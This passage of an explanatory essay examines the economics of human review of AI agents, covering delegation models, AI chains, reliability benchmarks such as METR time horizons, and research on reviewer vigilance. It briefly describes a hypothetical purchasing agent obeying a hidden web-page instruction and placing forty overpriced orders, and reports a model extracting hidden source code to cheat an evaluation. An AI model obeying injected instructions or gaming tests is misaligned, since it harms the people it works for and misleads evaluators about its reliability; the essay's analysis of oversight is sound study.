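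Consider a worker with an execution efficiency of 0.5, for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5 in effort, and a checking ability below about 0.18. By hand, the worker can expect 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5, or 2.0. Delegating without a check gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6, or 3.1. The same calculation for the institution uses its own stakes and its share of the effort:

| | By hand | Unchecked delegation | Change |
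|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| Institution's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 | −1.85 |

The worker knows the AI's true success rate and isn't careless by their own standards. Catching an error would let them redo the task, but they are so poor at spotting errors that even the first bit of checking takes more effort than it is worth. Delegation saves them 2.5 in effort and lowers their expected results by only 1.4.

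The worker starts to check when their checking ability exceeds 0.18, and checks more as that ability rises. The institution still loses until the ability reaches about 0.37. At 0.5, the worker catches about 40 percent of the AI's errors, the probability of success rises slightly above 0.75, and the institution gains 0.59 compared with work by hand.

The move between manual work and delegation is much more abrupt. For workers who are poor at checking, it happens at an execution efficiency of 0.72. Workers slightly above that level do every task by hand and succeed 75 percent of the time, while those slightly below it delegate every task unchecked and succeed 65 percent of the time. This happens because each delegated task brings the worker the same gain or loss, so the best share to delegate is either none or all. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster than the share delegated,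 some workers near the boundary delegated only part of their work, which smoothed the jump.

A better AI can therefore make results worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent. The switching point moves from 0.72 to 0.86, so a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and poor checking ability stops working by hand and delegates without checking. The worker's success rate then falls from 75 to 70 percent.

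Employers can reward checks as well as results if they can observe the checking. In the example with an efficiency of 0.5, a reward that covers a fifth of the effort of checking lowers the minimum checking ability at which workers start to check from 0.18 to 0.14. This helps some workers, but the least able checkers still delegate blindly.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the numbers do not show how common such workers are. The researchers also fitted the model to one clinician's records on 38 cases, counting a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7 percent of cases alone and 39.5 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8 percent. With the AI, average time per case fell from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9 percent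 of the AI's errors. The records fit the idea that AI help can save time and reduce accuracy. Because the study design determined when the clinician saw the AI's output, the records do not show what the clinician would have chosen. The model predicts that the clinician would prefer to work alone.

### When errors spread between actions

Under the break-even rule, it pays to review either all of a set of identical, independent actions or none of them. But reviewing only some can be cheaper when errors spread, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) shows with a hypothetical purchasing agent. The agent reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices, then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. Checking any one of those orders could have exposed the problem and prevented the later ones.

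In their model, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review and h is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action. The number β measures how much that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a).

Leaving a few more actions unreviewed saves c on each but adds h + 2βha in harm. The cheapest share is where these are equal,

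a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. If β is zero, errors do not spread and the choice is again all or nothing. With a $4 review and β at 1.5, the value in the book's examples, the costs per action are as follows:

| Basic harm, h | Cheapest share to leave unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost if people review everything | Cost if people review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
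| $3.20 | 8% | $3.97 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| $2.00 | 33% | $3.67 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| $1.20 | 78% | $2.91 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| $1.00 | 100% | $2.50 | $4.00 | $2.50 |

Darapaneni and colleagues give the 78 percent figure for an agent whose harm is "a third of review cost", but their formula gives 67 percent for exactly a third. It gives 78 percent when the harm is 0.3 of the review cost, as in the table. They also write that full autonomy is not worthwhile when harm is below review cost, because errors spread. With their own β, however, it becomes worthwhile once the harm falls to a quarter of the review cost.

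In the model, review ends gradually rather than suddenly as the AI improves. If an error costs $500 and reviewers catch every error, as assumed in the model, the firm reviews every action while the error rate is above 0.8 percent, then reviews a shrinking share until it stops at 0.2 percent. Partial review saves little even before that point. When h is $1.20, reviewing 22 percent of actions is only 9 cents cheaper per action than reviewing none, so a small mistake about the harm, or a manager's wish for a simpler process, could easily change the decision.

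*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar result with more general cost curves. Its model shows that partial review can be the cheapest choice, and that the best level of automation falls when failures are more frequent, do more harm or spread more readily. Darapaneni and colleagues add two limits that can override this calculation. The law may require a person to review certain decisions whatever the cost, and a firm may not have enough reviewers. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated the harm per unreviewed action or the rate at which errors spread in a real deployment. A firm therefore cannot yet use the model to decide how much to review.

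## Why delegation can rise suddenly in work with many steps

In much of the work that agents do, each step uses the result of the one before, and a person can let several steps run and check only the result at the end. One decision can then remove several checks at once, whereas the break-even rule for one action treats each check as a separate decision.

### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In one of their examples, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could ask an AI only for the draft. They could also ask it to find the data, do the analysis and write the draft, and then check only the draft themselves. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an AI chain.

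Let t be the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt at a step, and q the probability that the attempt succeeds. The person repeats this until the AI succeeds, so a single step takes t / q on average. In a chain, the person checks only the last step, but the AI must get every step right:

expected human time = t (last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Adding a step to the chain requires no extra check. It only makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps:

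| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI and a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step goes separately to whoever can do it at the lower cost, the person does steps 1 and 2 and the AI does step 3, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three steps in a chain, the total cost is only 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6, even though the AI usually fails at step 2.

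Step 1 accounts for most of the time saved. The AI does this step well, but checking its result takes as long as doing the work, so delegating step 1 alone saves no time. Chaining the steps removes that check and leaves only the final one. Step 2 goes to the AI because it lies between step 1 and the final check. With the other numbers unchanged, the arrangement that takes the least time gives step 2 to the AI if the AI succeeds at that step at least 12 percent of the time.

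How much an extra check adds to the total depends on which step it follows. If the person checks the AI's work after step 2 and again after step 3, the total is 16.7, only 1.1 more than with a single check at the end. A check after step 1 would cancel the whole saving.

### Why small improvements can change nothing

In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has a hard step followed by an easy one. These take as long as steps 2 and 3 above, respectively. The AI has a general quality a, between 0 and 1. It succeeds at the easy step with probability a and at the hard step with probability a¹¹.

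| AI quality | Success at the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | below 0.01% | Person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.4% | Person does the hard step and checks the AI's easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 9% | Same | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | Same | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both steps and the person checks only the end | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 90% | Same | 4.5 |

Below a quality of 0.5, improving the AI saves no time because nobody uses it. Raising quality from 0.60 to 0.90 saves 2.2 units of time, all on the easy step. At about 0.92, the chain becomes the arrangement that takes the least time, and further improvements save time on both steps. Raising quality from 0.90 to 0.99 saves 5.9 units.

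At the 0.92 threshold, the hard step passes suddenly from a person to the AI. Human time does not drop suddenly there, because both arrangements take the same amount. Just above the threshold, nobody checks the AI's result on the hard step separately, although the AI gets it right only about 42 percent of the time.

In this example, it never pays for the firm to have the AI do the hard step and then review that step separately. Unlike the firm in Hendrycks's story, this firm therefore delegates the step without first spending months reviewing the AI's work on it.

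In longer jobs, better AI spreads the checks further apart. Suppose a job has 100 equally difficult steps, each of which takes 5 minutes by hand, and one check takes 4 minutes. The formula then gives these chains:

| AI's success rate per step | Steps in the cheapest chain | Checkpoints in the job | Chance that one attempt at a chain succeeds | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 35% | 115 minutes |
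| 95% | 20 | 5 | 36% | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 37% | 11 minutes |

The cheapest chain has roughly as many steps as 1 divided by the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles its length. As the error rate falls, the reviewer still rejects nearly two-thirds of attempts but checks the work at fewer points. A better AI starts to reduce the share of attempts that fail only once the whole job fits into one chain.

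### Evidence from existing workflows

If people use AI in chains, the steps they give it should be next to each other. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in two collections of workflows. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations but not their order, so the researchers had a language model order them. The second, the Process Classification Framework, contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, and practitioners documented the order of the steps.

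The researchers used Anthropic's classification of millions of Claude conversations by O\*NET task to identify which steps people give to AI. They matched each business process step to the most similar O\*NET task and copied that task's label. Only 4 percent of the business steps were marked as done by AI, compared with 13 percent of the O\*NET tasks.

AI-executed steps clustered together. Runs of consecutive AI-executed steps averaged 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in random orderings of the steps. The runs were still short, though. An average of 1.45 means that at least 55 percent of the O\*NET runs contained a single step, so they had no earlier AI step that someone could skip checking.

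Clustering could also arise because neighboring tasks are often similar. If AI writes well, for example, people will use it for two writing tasks in a row without any chain. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task just before or after it was. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. In these narrower comparisons, tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

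The model also predicts that people will use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered. For example, a job might have two hard steps that take 6 units each by hand and two easier ones that take 8 each. Checking one AI attempt at an easier step takes 6 units, and the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time. If hard and easy steps alternate, a person does everything, for a total of 28 units. If the two easy steps are adjacent, the AI can do both before a single check, and the total drops to 24.2.

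The evidence on this prediction is mixed. In the business processes, among groups with the same share of AI-suited steps, those whose suitable steps were more scattered used AI for a smaller share of their steps. A one-standard-deviation increase in scattering was associated with a decrease in AI use of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations. In O\*NET, the estimates were close to zero and statistically insignificant. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues listed lower AI use in scattered jobs among the supported predictions, without this qualification. They now suggest that the effect appears only where the order of steps is well recorded. This is plausible, but the business processes cover a narrower range of work and have less reliable labels.

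None of these tests measures how often people skip a check. The researchers counted a step as AI-executed whether or not a person reviewed it, so a person may have read every intermediate result. The conversations also came from many users, and the researchers did not follow individual jobs from start to finish. The data fit the idea that people give neighboring steps to AI together, but the claim that people stop checking the steps in between is based on the model.

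### O-ring automation

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about sudden changes with a different argument. They build on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The theory describes work in which the quality of the product depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

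Suppose a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The product is worth $100 at perfect quality. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.9 for $30 per task.

| Tasks automated | Combined quality | Value of the product | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037 | $3.70 | $3.70 |
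| 1 | 0.9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.225 | $22.50 | −$7.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | $81.00 | $21.00 |

The firm would lose money by buying one machine but would benefit from buying two. If machine quality rises gradually from a low level, the firm automates nothing until quality reaches about 0.80 and then automates two tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when its quality improves smoothly.

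In an AI chain, the person saves time by no longer looking at the intermediate steps, while in O-ring automation, the person gives more attention to the work that remains. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. If the remaining task is to check the AI's work, automation could improve the checks, provided the employer doesn't fill the saved time with more cases.

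People may also keep doing tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with related work. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) shows that automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks may therefore have little effect on output, while automating the rest has a much larger effect. For example, an accountant might keep entering some invoices by hand to stay familiar with the accounts, and stop only when AI can handle the related work too.

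### What a final check can miss

In the chain model, the final check finds every failure. Long chains depend heavily on this, because each failed attempt gives the reviewer another chance to accept bad work. If Q is the probability that an attempt succeeds and k is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − Q) × (1 − k) / [Q + (1 − Q) × (1 − k)].

In the three-step example, Q is only 0.26. The table compares the chain with the AI's work on step 3 alone, where Q is 0.9:

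| Catch rate | Wrong results accepted from step 3 alone | Wrong results accepted from the three-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 12.7% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 36.7% |

A reviewer who misses failures also seems faster, because accepting a bad result ends the retries. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of failures, the chain takes 9.9 units of human time instead of 15.6. A manager who measured only time would see an improvement. If the person does steps 1 and 2 correctly by hand, the chain is the better choice at this catch rate only if a wrong result causes a loss worth less than about 74 units of time.

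Long chains may also make failures harder to catch. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only drafted it or also did the analysis. But a well-written report can be based on the wrong customer data, and the reviewer may have to go back through the earlier steps to notice. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining can still be worthwhile if each added step makes the check somewhat longer. In the three-step example, the final check could grow from 4 units to 9 before the chain lost its advantage over assigning each step separately.

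In the model, firms can redesign jobs over a longer period and pay only for the skills those jobs require. Nobody handles the intermediate steps, so the worker needs only the skill to check the last one. A firm that saves money this way could end up with a reviewer who cannot recognize a mistake in the middle of the chain.

In the model, failed attempts also do no harm beyond the time spent checking them. This is reasonable for a draft report or code in a sandbox, but not for a chain that includes a refund or an email to a customer. The three-step chain fails 2.9 times on average before it succeeds, and the saving would disappear if each failure did more than about 7 units of harm. A firm could end the chain just before the action that could do harm and require approval there. In the model, an extra check after step 2 reduces the benefit very little, but one after step 1 cancels it.

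Steps may not fail independently, either. If an AI succeeds at each of ten steps 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, it completes the chain about 60 percent of the time. If all the failures fall in the same 5 percent of jobs, it completes the chain 95 percent of the time, so delegating the long chain becomes worthwhile much earlier than the formula suggests. But in those 5 percent of jobs, the AI may fail on every retry, leaving the person to do the work. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work, makes the related point that a high success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average.

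*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against calculating a task's success rate by simply multiplying independent success rates for each step. Experienced workers judged AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On average, 60 percent of responses were usable without edits, and tasks that took people ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. If the longer tasks had ten times as many steps and failures were independent, success would have dropped from 60 percent to 0.6 percent. However, longer tasks may not have proportionally more steps, and the workers judged finished text rather than an agent's actions. Mertens and colleagues note that earlier work on research and software tasks found that success fell much more steeply with task length.

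### Sudden changes in firms and a smooth total

Total delegation across the economy may rise steadily even if every firm delegates in jumps. Suppose 1,000 firms each start delegating a long chain of steps to AI at a different level of AI quality, with these switching points spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00. Each 0.01 rise in quality then leads 50 more firms to switch, so the total grows steadily. If 900 of the firms instead had switching points between 0.92 and 0.93, the total would jump as quality rose through that range.

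Demirer and colleagues show mathematically that an economy can respond smoothly even if each firm's production methods are rigid. Here, firms differ in how well they can use the same AI. When supervising AI becomes cheaper relative to other work, no firm changes its mix of labor, but the set of firms that find AI worthwhile changes. The researchers derived the spread of ability across firms that produces the smooth formula, so their result shows that a smooth total response is possible, but not that it is likely.

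The total also depends on how AI improves. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models did better by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which makes a sudden change across many kinds of work less likely. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from production drives further automation. The pace of automation in the model can vary a great deal in the short run, but even an economy that eventually automates everything does so slowly in the long run.

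Firms may still switch at the same time if one event affects all of them. In the example with evenly spread thresholds, if a single new model raised AI quality from 0.80 to 0.95, 750 of the 1,000 firms would switch. A supplier could have a similar effect by changing a default setting that many firms use.

A steady trend in overall AI use is therefore weak evidence of how suddenly individual firms drop their checks. Demirer and colleagues point out that economy-wide data cannot show how steps are arranged within a workflow. Researchers need records of individual workflows to see whether people still check the intermediate steps.

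## Tests of how reliable AI agents are

A firm applying the break-even rule needs to know whether its AI has passed the reliability threshold, which was 99 percent in the example of a $4 review and a $500 error. Public tests give some idea of how far agents are from that level. On long tasks, even the best agents fail much more than 1 percent of the time.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents more than a hundred software tasks with clear success criteria. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks so it can learn how long they take a person. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

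A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee may finish a "two-hour task" in less than two hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values as of October 2026. The last column divides the first horizon by the second.

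| Model (2025–26) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

These are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and 27 to 170 minutes at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, including the 50% figure for Mythos Preview.

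In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

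Cheating makes some of these measurements hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust. An employer who looked only at the finished work might accept some of these attempts and so overestimate the agent's reliability.

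### The constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one horizon to another in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive material decays. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task,

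probability of success = 0.5^(t / H).

When the required reliability is high, the longest task an agent can be given is about 1.44 × H × the acceptable error rate, where H is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a 10-hour horizon could therefore do tasks of up to about 9 minutes with a 1 percent failure rate. Ord found that the model fit METR's early 2025 data fairly well.

The later data fit Ord's model less well. If the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent, but the ratios in the table range from 4.3 to 10.3. When fitted to the 50% horizon, the model underestimates how often agents fail at shorter tasks. For a 70-minute task, it predicts that Opus 4.6 would fail about 6.5% of the time, while METR's curve gives 20%.

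The difference grows at higher levels of reliability. The last column below extends a curve of the kind METR uses, with a ratio of 6 between the two horizons:

| Required success rate | Longest task under a constant failure rate | Longest task on a METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 35 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 95 seconds |
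| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 5 seconds |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Shorter tasks may not always be safer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds for other work, a firm that gives an agent 2-minute tasks instead of 30-minute ones will see nearly as many failures per task, whereas Ord's model predicts about one-fifteenth as many.

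Metavert estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If both hold, and the 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon, agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks as long as today's 50% horizon in about 11 months. They will reach 99% on those tasks in about two years under a constant failure rate, or three years on the METR-style curve. Even on the slower path, agents would reach the $500 example's threshold on many day-long tasks before 2030.

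### Complete pieces of work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether an agent's finished work is good enough to use. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

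FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests how well AI agents make changes to software. A change counts as a success if the project's maintainer would merge it, a stricter standard than whether the code runs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent.

These scores are far below 99 percent, but they have risen enough that a client now has far less to review. If attempts were independent, a client in October 2025 would have had to check an average of 40 results to find one acceptable project, compared with 2.4 at a success rate of 41.3 percent. Using AI with a human reviewer therefore becomes worthwhile long before using it without one. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of bad results, reviewing work that fails 58.7 percent of the time is worthwhile as long as the review costs less than 47 percent of the loss from a bad result.

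*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Average success and consistency

An average success rate does not distinguish an agent that might fail at any task from one that always fails at the same tasks. Suppose two agents both average 80 percent. The first has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent tries every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on about 17 percent of tasks and the second on 80 percent. τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, reports the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, a stricter score called pass^k.

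The second agent is much easier to delegate to, because a firm can find out which tasks it does well and review only the others. With the first agent, the firm has to review every task where an error would be expensive.

Real agents are somewhere in between. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, the agent would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Retrying is therefore less useful than the AI chain formula implies.

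Researchers at Princeton, including Narayanan and Kapoor, have tried to measure reliability separately from average success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues divide it into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes in the request or the conditions
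- predictability, or whether its confidence indicates when it will fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Those models came out before the late 2026 results above, so newer agents may do better.

### How much review a reliability target requires

Predictability can matter as much as accuracy when a person reviews only some of the work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In a typical case, the agent judged whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan and stated its confidence. Under the review policy, a clinician would take over every case where its confidence fell below a cutoff.

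If c is the share of cases accepted without review, a the agent's success rate on them and h the reviewer's success rate on the others, then

overall reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They required 95 percent confidence that overall reliability was at least 76 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

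Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90 percent of these cases correctly, but no clinician reviewed them. They then repeated the analysis with other values. When they lowered the assumption to 80 percent, the average share of cases that needed review, across all systems and a range of reliability targets, rose from 53.0 to 76.3 percent. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, a person would have had to review every case.

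A firm with poor reviewers should drop review sooner under the break-even rule, but it has to review more if it must reach a fixed level of reliability, because each review contributes less. The reviewers were assumed to be right 90 percent of the time, and the agents did worse than that even on the cases they were most confident about, so no cutoff could raise overall reliability above 90 percent.

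The review burden also depended on the definition of success. In 21.9 percent of runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while still reaching the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted all such runs as failures, the average review burden rose from 53.0 to 69.8 percent. A hospital that needs only the verdict could therefore review less than one that must be able to defend how the agent reached it.

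### Why an average does not locate the threshold

Benchmarks usually count every failure equally, whether it would cost $20 or $1 million, although a firm's reliability threshold depends on that cost. They also average over tasks on which the same agent performs very differently.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If a review costs $4 and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error costs $20, review saves money only when more than 25 percent of tasks fail. A firm that relied on the overall failure rate of 54 percent would review everything, but it would save money by not reviewing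 the training-run checks, since only 21 percent of them fail.

Narrower categories help only to a limited extent. In the hospital audits, the systems were right 85.6 percent of the time when they answered "yes" and 33.6 percent of the time when they called the evidence medically ambiguous. Their average stated confidence differed much less, at 89 and 80 percent.

Benchmarks also favor tasks whose answers software can check. Much of this work needs less human review anyway, because companies can run similar automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that required more judgment. In one, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found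 that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

A firm's own task may also be easier than the benchmark. An agent that handles one kind of refund, with clear instructions and a limit on the amount, could be far more reliable than its score on varied projects suggests. The firm could confirm this only by testing the agent on a large number of those refunds. Even a perfect score on all 228 of METR's tasks would show only that the error rate on similar tasks was below about 1.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound is too high to justify dropping the $4 review in the $500 example.

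## Experiments on people watching machines that rarely fail

The break-even rule assumes a reviewer's catch rate is fixed, but the rate may fall as the AI improves. Psychologists have studied three ways this could happen. Attention can fade during a long watch, people may search less thoroughly once errors are rare, and they may stop reading warnings after seeing many harmless ones. These problems call for different remedies. For example, a break can refresh a tired reviewer, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for an error that occurs once in 10,000 actions.

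A falling catch rate can cancel some or all of the benefit of a better AI, as in this invented example:

| AI's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 4% | 40% | 24 |
| 2% | 40% | 12 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 4 percent, more errors get past the reviewer than before. Below 2 percent, the finished work has fewer errors than it did at the start, even if the reviewer catches nothing. But an employer who still assumed that the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors would expect 2 errors per 1,000 actions to remain with the best AI in the table, when the actual number would be 10.

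### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals as the flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps.

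Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, and their performance usually falls more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If this holds for people who supervise agents, harmful actions are harder to catch in a rapid stream of harmless ones.

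A watcher may start reporting fewer signals either because they have become less able to tell signals from other events or because they now require more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In many experiments, people's ability held steady but they became more reluctant to report signals, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Ability seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

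A reviewer of AI actions could become more reluctant for the same reason. An unfamiliar file name might appear in 90 percent of an agent's wrong actions and 5 percent of its correct ones. If a tenth of all actions are wrong, an action with an unfamiliar file name is wrong two times out of three. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, an action with an unfamiliar file name is wrong less than 2 percent of the time, and the reviewer will probably learn to ignore the sign. Yet if an error costs $500 and a $4 investigation always shows whether the action is wrong, each investigation still prevents almost $9 of expected loss.

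Some tasks show little or no vigilance decrement. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with hardly any decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. Practice may explain some of the difference, since people who had trained on a task until it became automatic performed steadily throughout the session. Reviewing varied code might therefore hold a person's attention better than watching a clock, but reviewers whose performance stays steady could still miss many errors.

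### Rare errors that stay on the screen

Mackworth's signals disappeared if nobody noticed them, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until somebody answers it. In this respect the reviewer's job is more like a radiologist's. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also distinguishes vigilance tasks, which have brief signals, from medical screening, where the expert can study each image for as long as necessary. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

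People often miss rare targets even when they have time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the problem in 2005 with a laboratory search experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites that experiment and later ones in reporting that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of images or fewer.

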